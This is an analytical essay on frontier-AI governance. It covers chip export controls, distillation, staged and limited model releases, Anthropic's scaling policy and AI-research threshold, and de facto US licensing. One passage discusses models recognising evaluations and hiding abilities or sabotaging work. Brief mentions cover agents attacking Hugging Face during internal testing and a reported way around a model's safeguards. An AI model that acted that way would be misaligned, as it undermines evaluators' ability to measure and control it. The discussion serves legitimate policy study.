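| Chip controls since 2022 | Smaller Chinese clusters and heavy use of rented chips | Why GLM-5.5 slipped in this particular month |
| Safeguards against distillation | Part of GLM-5.5's missed date | A shortage of chips |
| The rule of 19 November 2026 | An expected delay into 2027 and longer intervals at Moonshot | Delays that came before it |

Some of the delay may have been due to the model's size rather than American policy. GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November, and companies often miss deadlines when they attempt such a large increase.

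Blocking distillation is also difficult while several companies offer strong models. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Moonshot switched to those companies' models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. A safeguard at one laboratory may therefore do little more than shift requests to another, unless all the leading laboratories adopt it.

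### Did the controls fail or work?

People who think the controls failed can point out that four years after the United States tried to cut China off from advanced chips, Chinese developers are less than a year behind and release their model weights for anyone to download. Gupta and Reddie also argue that the controls had the wrong target. The 2022 rule was supposed to slow China's military modernisation, but many military uses of AI need little compute. Ukraine's forces use models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Chinese developers have compiled a dataset for training a system to recognise radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Limits on data-centre chips would not prevent that kind of work.

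The case that the controls worked depends on what would have happened without them. China has plenty of energy and skilled engineers, so its companies could have bought huge numbers of Nvidia chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. If Chinese models are this close to American ones despite such a difference in hardware, they might be even closer without it.

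Both sides can be partly right, because efficiency gains change how many years of lead a hardware advantage provides. As with a fixed ceiling, a developer with 1/k of the leader's compute trails by roughly ln k / ln r years, where r is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year.

The next table compares an American compute advantage of 8 to 1, about what Wang and Parrack estimate, with a hypothetical 3 to 1 without controls. It assumes that both countries devote the same share of their compute to their best models.

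| Yearly fall in compute needed | Lag at 8 to 1 | Lag at 3 to 1 | Effect of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 23 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| 10× | 11 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 16× | 9 months | 5 months | 4 months |

The observed lag of six to nine months fits the faster rates much better than the 3× that people expected in 2024. On this rough calculation, the controls still hold China back, but by four or five months instead of nearly a year. Distillation is one reason the rates are so high, so effective limits on it would strengthen the chip controls. If those limits slowed catch-up progress from 16× to 10× a year, the lag would grow by about two months with no change in hardware.

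The 3 to 1 ratio is a guess, and better evidence would have to come from changes in access to chips and American models. After 17 February 2027, some Chinese laboratories may lose most of their overseas compute. If their models then fall further behind while those of companies with enough domestic chips do not, chips were the bottleneck and the earlier controls had gaps. If the laboratories keep pace on much less compute, efficiency matters more than the controls' supporters believe. But American companies tightened their safeguards against distillation at about the same time, so researchers would have to compare laboratories that lost mainly chips with laboratories that lost mainly access to American models. It would also help to know how many chips each Chinese company used for its leading models and where those chips were, which outsiders have so far mostly had to learn from leaks.

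### Lost sales, smuggling and Huawei

Nvidia has borne part of the cost of the controls. When the US government began to require licences in 2025 for the H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market, the company took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Data-centre owners in Asia are now looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times. The rent for Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 per cent in the weeks after October, although other factors may have contributed.

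Smuggling is another drawback of the controls, since it weakens them and enriches people who break the rules. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. At $40,000 each, that would buy 250,000 B300s, equivalent to about 600,000 H100s and more than seven times Horinger's capacity. The true number could be very different, because nobody has a reliable count.

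Critics also expected the controls to strengthen the Chinese chip industry they were meant to hold back, and Huawei's sales have grown quickly. SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and Epoch AI expects nearly twice as many in 2026. Huawei has had more customers at home because it faces less competition from Nvidia. Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even where licences exist, so relaxing the controls may not win those customers back.

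Controls on finished chips gave Huawei customers, but controls on equipment and memory limit how many of them it can supply. These restrictions keep SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, from matching the density of its Taiwanese rival TSMC, and Epoch AI expects this to last until at least 2030. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

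Chinese companies are nevertheless switching to domestic chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes these chips as already running popular models and beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. DeepSeek, which became known for models trained on Nvidia's H800, reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. Each has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, so together they would roughly match Horinger's computing power. They would also take half of the 320,000 or so that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

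## Did it help to hold back models and research?

Export controls keep chips from a rival, but a developer can also hold back its own models or research. OpenAI, founded as a non-profit, first planned to share its work. In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, quoted in Fortune (2015), it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. The founders wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. But OpenAI soon added, on an early page about its mission, that in the long term it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons.

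In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguished between the things a developer might be open about. He expected more openness to do mostly good in the short term, but he worried about the period when several developers are close to building very advanced AI. Openness about safety methods and goals would probably still help then. Openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities could bring competitors level with each other, and a developer with no lead would fall behind if it adopted a safety measure that slowed its work or reduced performance. The case for sharing code therefore depends on how far away that period is and, Bostrom added, on whether one counts only people alive today or future generations too.

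### GPT-2, stage by stage

OpenAI first withheld a model for fear of misuse on 14 February 2019. The model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. It wrote reasonable passages on familiar subjects about half the time, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. It published a version with 8 per cent of the parameters, and admitted that it was unsure of the decision and that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

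| 2019 | Largest version released | Share of full size | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | OpenAI calls the decision an experiment |
| May | 355 million | 23% | OpenAI thinks many others could already train a model this good |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups have told OpenAI they replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | OpenAI has seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

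OpenAI gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions of GPT-2, and some of their results were worrying. In a Cornell study, 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out the better samples. The Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI thought a platform would need a detector that was at least 99.9 per cent accurate, but its own caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text. After nine months, though, OpenAI had found some online discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no actual cases. Readers also found the full model's text barely more credible than the half-size model's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), which made it easier for OpenAI to release the full model.

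By then a copy of the full model had been public since August, when two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. Connor Leahy had been working on another copy in June, also on chips provided by someone else, and described it in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. Holding back the full model therefore gained about six months. The last two and a half months of the schedule gained almost nothing, and OpenAI kept to it mainly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

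### Was it a false alarm?

OpenAI's 2019 warning about misuse of GPT-2 was premature. Jack Clark, who ran policy at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, reviewed it five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He found that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better models released far later, and with less effect than he had expected. He thought one mistake was to imagine a misuser as skilled as OpenAI. Few such people exist, and misuse spread only when products like ChatGPT made the technology easy for everyone else to use.

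The false alarm did fairly little harm. Developers could build on the smaller versions in the meantime, and one had a tool for completing computer code by July. But withholding GPT-2 had two less obvious drawbacks. First, Clark suspects that it provoked people into copying the model to prove a point, and that a plain release would have led to fewer copies. The Brown team's report gives this some support, since the team wrote it partly to show that OpenAI's strategy wrongly assumed the model was hard to copy. Second, Vanya Cohen, one of the two students, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for recognising their own output.

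OpenAI said it wanted to establish a habit before it was needed. Clark said in 2019 that the field would one day need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed somebody had to create them. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release had achieved little for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent. Others followed within months. Hugging Face chose not to release the largest GPT-2 in its own demonstration, and the Allen Institute for AI held back the largest versions of its similar model, Grover. Supporters of the 2023 pause also argued for it as a rehearsal. Both rehearsals have the same weakness, which is that people may take the next warning less seriously, but a company can rehearse a staged release alone, unlike a pause.

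No release schedule could have kept GPT-2's abilities scarce for long. Clark estimated that training the model would cost about $250 by 2024, and by January 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy had reduced the cost to about $73 (quoted in Willison 2026). Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. That is right about any fixed level of ability, but the value of a delay of some months at the frontier depends on what people do with the time.

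### Access through an interface

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights entirely when it launched the model in June 2020. Customers sent text to the company's servers and received the model's reply, so OpenAI could watch for abuse and cut off abusers, which it could not do if people had the weights. BLOOM, the first freely downloadable model of the same size, appeared 25 months later. That is four times as long as the Brown students took, probably because making a copy of GPT-3 cost millions of dollars and few organisations with that much money wanted to give the result away.

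In February 2023 Meta tried something in between, offering the weights of LLaMA, a family of models from 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the files publicly. In Meta's own tests the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, so anyone with a good home computer could now run a model of that quality, 33 months after GPT-3's launch. According to Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Stability AI had first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through its own servers, but those weights also leaked, 12 days later.

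Offering a model only through an interface does not prevent distillation, in which others train their own model on its outputs. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated by a refined version of GPT-3, for less than $600. A developer who keeps the weights secret can therefore control how people use that model, but has much less control over how soon others can imitate it.

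The US government considered restricting open weights and decided against it. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence on the risks open models pose beyond those of closed models and existing technology, and to be ready to act. That month Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version was then among the best open-weight models. If the government had blocked it, people would have waited at most five months for something as good, because DeepSeek published V3 in December. American developers would have lost their place in open models to a Chinese company that a US rule could not have stopped.

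The advice to monitor has a serious limit, because an open model's weights cannot be withdrawn once they are released. Testers can still measure the model's abilities at that point, as the British and American governments did with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Monitoring is more useful when a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model and open models follow some months later, as they generally have, because officials then have warning and time to prepare.

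### The limited releases of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. This time the developer could cite measurements. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was the first to complete both of the simulated network attacks that the UK government's AI Security Institute used as tests. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 security flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

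Anthropic let about 50 organisations that maintain important software use the model to find flaws in their code before attackers had a similar one. Willison, a software developer who was not among them, thought the risk was credible and the extra time was a reasonable trade-off. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a public release. Eighteen days later it evidently judged its safeguards strong enough, and released Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class, to the public (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026).

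OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 was shorter and had a different immediate cause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, dates it to 26 June, and OpenAI said it limited access at the US government's request. OpenAI had also strengthened its protections against misuse for hacking, so cyber ability was part of the background, but it did not cite a test result as the reason for the limit. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, reports that the public got the model 13 days later.

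| Model | What the developer held back | Length | When others had an equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Full-size weights | Almost 9 months | After 6 months |
| GPT-3 | Weights | No end date | After 25 months (same size) or 33 months (better, by leak) |
| LLaMA | Weights, except for approved researchers | No end date | After about a week, by leak |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Public access | 9 weeks, until Fable 5 | After about 3 months, an open-weight model with part of its cyber ability |
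| GPT-5.6 | Public access | 13 days | The public release came first |

### Can defenders use the time?

In 2019, a few months' warning gave people little they could fix, because readers do not become permanently harder to fool and the detectors were never good enough. But once maintainers have corrected a software flaw and users have installed the update, no later model can exploit it. Giving defenders a strong model a month before everyone else can therefore permanently reduce the danger, if somebody makes the repairs.

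At first, most repairs lagged far behind discoveries. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in about a month. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious and found that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

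The number of fixes was still low after almost five months. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings of all severities. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 of them as fixed and 2,096 as reported but not yet fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity, who works for a security company, could not reconcile the figures. Even at the dashboard's higher rate, maintainers would need about two more years to clear the reports they already had. The model had rated 92 per cent of the findings as serious, but maintainers rated only 51 per cent that way.

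Schneier, a security expert, noticed the same shortage of fixes in his post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The denial is hard to reconcile with the British test results, but the objection about details is fair. Anthropic replies that publishing a flaw before users have the fix would help attackers, so outsiders have to wait for most of the evidence.

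Companies that could repair their own code moved much faster than open-source projects. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source projects lacked people to check reports and write fixes, and early access to a stronger model did not change that. The nine weeks of early access were clearly valuable to Mozilla, which had its own engineers, but a volunteer with a long queue of reports gained much less and might have gained more from paid help.

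Limited access also leaves out defenders who were not invited. In a statement about GPT-5.6 quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI said the government's process kept the best tools from cyber defenders, among others, and should not become the long-term default. Cohen had said much the same about GPT-2. OpenAI's own scheme, which Neowin contrasts with Anthropic's, was broader and let thousands of verified developers use its models for security work with fewer restrictions. Since the weights stay on the company's servers, adding a defender does not risk a leak like LLaMA's, though it does add another account that somebody could misuse. Anthropic has since widened access too, with *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

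Someone also has to choose who gets early access to a model. The 2021 Stanford paper *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggested that a neutral board do this, partly because testers who depend on a developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. Anthropic chose its own partners for Mythos, and OpenAI shared the names of its partners with the government.

How much a delay helps depends on whether the flaws are fixed before an equivalent model arrives. Kimi K3 came out about three months after Mythos Preview, with weights that anyone could download. In the government tests, it was far behind the best American models at exploiting software flaws. If it had matched them, attackers would have had a model that capable while most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects were still unfixed.

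## How did licensing and capability-triggered commitments fare?

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of what the model could do in tests, not how much compute it had used. Two proposals from 2023 would have made this the general rule. Under licensing, a developer would need a government's permission to release a powerful model, and perhaps to train one. Under a capability-triggered commitment, the developer promises to add safeguards once tests show a dangerous ability. Neither proposal requires a forecast of how much compute a dangerous model will take, but both assume that tests will give clear results and that safeguards will be ready in time.

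### What the proposals required

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea, citing aviation, drug manufacturing and banking as precedents. To get a deployment licence, a developer would have to show that a finished model met safety standards. A development licence would apply earlier, and could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each large training run. Anderljung and colleagues thought a deployment licence alone might not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies often use models internally first.

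"Frontier AI Regulation" opposed licensing the AI systems of 2023 because doing so could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. It reserved licensing for activities that might cause large-scale harm and that milder rules could not handle. It also acknowledged that nobody yet had a good set of tests for dangerous abilities. It suggested initially using a very large amount of training compute to identify the models to regulate, so its scheme would have started with much the same forecast as a compute threshold.

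Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 19 September 2023 worked as follows:

1. The company names a danger level, such as the ability to give serious help to somebody making a biological weapon.
2. It tests its models for that ability at set intervals.
3. If a model reaches the level, the company applies a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, requires stronger protection than ASL-2 against misuse and against theft of the weights.
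4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company stops. In the original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023, with four levels of risk from low to critical. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk with safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

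### Testing by effective compute

Anthropic's first policy still tied testing to compute. It required a round of tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, so a developer that doubled both would have to test again. OpenAI set its threshold at a twofold increase.

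A rule like this adjusts to faster progress without an amendment, unlike the fixed thresholds in the US order and the EU's AI Act. At the rates people expected in 2023, with compute growing 4.5-fold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, effective compute would quadruple every 6.6 months. If efficiency instead improved tenfold a year, it would quadruple every 4.4 months. A developer that measured effective compute well would also have had to test o1, because reasoning training raised the model's ability far more than it raised the number of operations used in training.

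Effective compute is hard to measure well because researchers disagree widely about the rate of efficiency gains. Anthropic's policy also called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the danger. In October 2024, according to Anthropic's revision log (2026), the company conceded that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish this buffer and could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques. It had also completed one round of tests three days late and run some tests without basic methods for getting the best out of a model, such as asking it to reason step by step. The revised policy extended the interval between tests to six months.

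### When the tests stopped giving clear answers

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards, part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in May 2025. In its account of the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success because the policy pushed the company to build better classifiers (programs that block dangerous questions and answers) at a reasonable cost.

The same account acknowledges that the danger levels were much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high either, since knowing biology is only part of making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic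 applied the safeguards as a precaution in such cases, but found that its uncertainty gave it a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act.

Tests of whether AI could do AI research had a similar problem. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level research work, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied more on subjective judgement than the company would like. Its risk report that month used a staff survey as part of its evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May, objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of low risk. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic's best research tests had saturated by August, meaning that models scored near the maximum and the tests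 could no longer show how much further models had improved.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and might then behave better than it would in ordinary use or hide an ability. METR (2026) raised this concern in March, in its review of a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Evaluators can see saturation in the scores, but a model that hides an ability gets the same scores as one that lacks it.

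A correct test result does not help if the safeguard then fails. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The protection had been partly missing, and the company had not noticed at the time.

### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version committed the company to pause if it could not keep risk at an acceptable level. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes nonbinding safety goals, as well as a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

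Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and that governments had been slower to act on safety than it had hoped. It also said that some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

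Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders considered this a broken commitment, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but many readers had understood the pause as unconditional. OpenAI had reserved a similar right in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI did pause training in 2026, but in response to incidents.

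The commitments of 2023 depended on a forecast about politics as well as one about testing. Anthropic had expected that by the time models reached the higher levels, the danger would be obvious and governments would help enforce safeguards. That forecast proved wrong, and Anthropic changed its promise to pause before keeping it had required any sacrifice. The less demanding parts of the policy have lasted better. California, New York and the EU now expect the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

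### The threshold for AI research

The AI-research threshold is meant to give early warning that AI is accelerating its own development, which could bring every other danger sooner. Anthropic has changed the threshold's definition several times.

| Policy version | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Two separate levels: AI can fully automate entry-level research work, or it can bring two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year |
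| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| July 2026 | AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at up to five times their cost, or Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI, plausibly because of automation |

Doubling the rate of progress means squaring the factor by which effective compute grows each year. In the July policy's example, compute and efficiency each normally triple in a year, so effective compute grows 9-fold, and twice the progress would be 81-fold growth. In 2025 Anthropic had estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year on average from 2018 to 2024, which put its threshold at roughly 1,000-fold. The July version compares progress with a measured baseline, so it depends less on getting that estimate right.

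In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. The company was less certain in a private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

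METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, and its staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. The main measurement compares growth in Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

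| Estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main measurement | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

The threshold of two lies well inside most of these ranges, so no one can tell from the published data whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers with full access would probably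 have disagreed.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that research is only one source of progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, researchers have to find improvements two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

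rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

and labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten to allow for good ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12×, which is close, but METR's earlier research found that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It amended the filing on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

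The words "observe or expect" in the definition made this possible. They let the trigger apply before the danger arrives, which a test of existing models cannot do, but they also add a forecast to a policy designed to need fewer forecasts. The company makes that forecast itself and has commercial reasons to err in either direction, because fast improvement attracts investors but crossing the threshold brings extra duties.

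The duties are fairly light. If Anthropic removes important information from a risk report that covers models above the threshold, outside experts must review the full version and publish their findings. Anthropic also promises to delay development until it can make a strong case for safety, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. That condition hardly applied in November, when OpenAI's best model was next to Anthropic's at the top of Epoch AI's index. Under the 2023 approach, Anthropic would have had to either stop or put in place safeguards it had never fully defined.

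METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were already past the threshold. If so, the company declared the threshold crossed nearly four months late. At double speed, that delay would equal almost eight months of progress at the old pace. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, so the delay did no known harm. But a delay that long could matter a good deal if progress keeps accelerating.

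### Licensing without a licensing law

The United States had no licensing law for AI in June 2026, but within a month the government was deciding who could use three of the leading models. At the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework that let officials examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days, mainly for their ability to help with cyberattacks. HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and that the government had not published the criteria for which models the order covered.

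On 12 June the Commerce Department used export law instead. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, even if that person lived in the United States, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Claude Fable 5, which had been public for three days. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. On 26 June the department let Anthropic offer the other model, Mythos 5, to a small set of approved organisations, according to Stratfor, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted customers the same day. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare.

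Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this "the worst version" of a licensing regime. The government acted after the release, apparently because Amazon had reported a way around the model's safeguards, and applied no agreed test of what makes a model too dangerous. Its poor relations with Anthropic also made its motive hard to judge. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, since the administration reportedly completed it in August and kept it secret.

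The argument is persuasive about June, when a company that released a model without approval could lose the model within days. It is harder to assess for the months since, because outsiders cannot see the framework's terms for developers. Companies can formally decline to take part, but few would want to after what happened to Fable 5.

### Would a law passed in 2023 have done better?

A licensing statute could have required published standards, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal. The decision would also have come before release, so customers would not have built on a model and then lost it. Such a law would almost certainly have been more predictable than the events of June 2026.

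It is less clear that licensing would have made people safer. A deployment licence would not have covered two of the most worrying developments of 2026, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing and Anthropic's acceleration came from models its own staff were using. Only a development licence would have covered either, as Anderljung and colleagues foresaw. Neither licence would have stopped people from downloading DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K3, which Chinese companies trained outside American jurisdiction.

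A regulator would also have faced the same testing problems as Anthropic, probably with fewer experts. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in less than three years, while the EU has not yet changed its compute threshold. If Congress had written the tests of 2023 into law, the results would soon have had little to do with how dangerous the models were. Anderljung and colleagues warned that regulation could lock in outdated rules in this way, and wanted governments to invest in standards before imposing strict rules.

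Delay is probably less of a problem than critics suggest, provided the regulator keeps to its deadline. A 30-day wait for every model would make each release a month later, but the delays wouldn't accumulate, because developers could work on the next model in the meantime. A month still matters when the American lead over China is only six to nine months, and Stratfor warns that restrictions could help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. An understaffed agency could take much longer than a month.

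Licensing would have cost small developers proportionally more. If a licence required $1 million of tests and paperwork, then at the prices MIRI assumes it would add 1 per cent to the cost of a 10²⁶-FLOP training run but 10 per cent to that of a 10²⁵-FLOP run. By mid-2025, companies other than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had trained 14 of the 33 known models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for smaller organisations, which would help with the expense but would not shorten the wait for a licence.

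The more serious worry is capture, where the regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Those companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models. Established firms can also benefit from rules that keep out competitors, which is why Altman's support for licensing made some people suspicious. Anderljung and colleagues recommended independent advisers and a waiting period before officials could work for companies they had regulated. But an article in Just Security argues that even a voluntary order can strengthen industry and the White House together, so the lack of a statute does not protect against capture.

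Licensing in 2023 and 2024 would also have produced mostly false positives, since no model released in those years caused the large-scale harm that licensing was meant to prevent. The case for licensing is stronger for 2026, when models could carry out network attacks from start to finish. Another article in Just Security supports mandatory review and describes the June order as a useful start, because the order calls for a government benchmark to measure when a model's cyber abilities become dangerous. No such benchmark existed in 2023, so a licensing agency set up that year would have had to make its first decisions without one.

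## Which proposals have the smallest worst-case regret?

Whether a licensing law was worth passing in 2023 depended on how likely the dangerous trajectories were, and people could not agree on that. Minimax regret lets a government choose without settling the question. Savage proposed it in 1951 in a review of a book by Abraham Wald, another statistician. Wald had studied the rule of choosing whichever action has the best worst result, which Savage thought too pessimistic. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the main rules side by side. If w(c, s) is the result of policy c on trajectory s, and p(s) is the probability of that trajectory, then

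- expected value: choose the c with the largest Σ p(s) × w(c, s)
- maximin (Wald): choose the c with the largest minimum of w(c, s) over all s
- minimax regret (Savage): choose the c with the smallest maximum regret over all s

Of the three rules, only expected value needs probabilities. Before applying any of them, one should discard dominated policies, which another policy beats on at least one trajectory and at least equals on the rest. Decision theory provides no single correct rule for choosing among the remaining policies. Dominitz and Manski favour minimax regret because it limits how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one, whichever trajectory occurs. Guggenberger and Huang (2024), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, add that a decision based on false probabilities can turn out badly, and that maximin often ranks every option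 equally.

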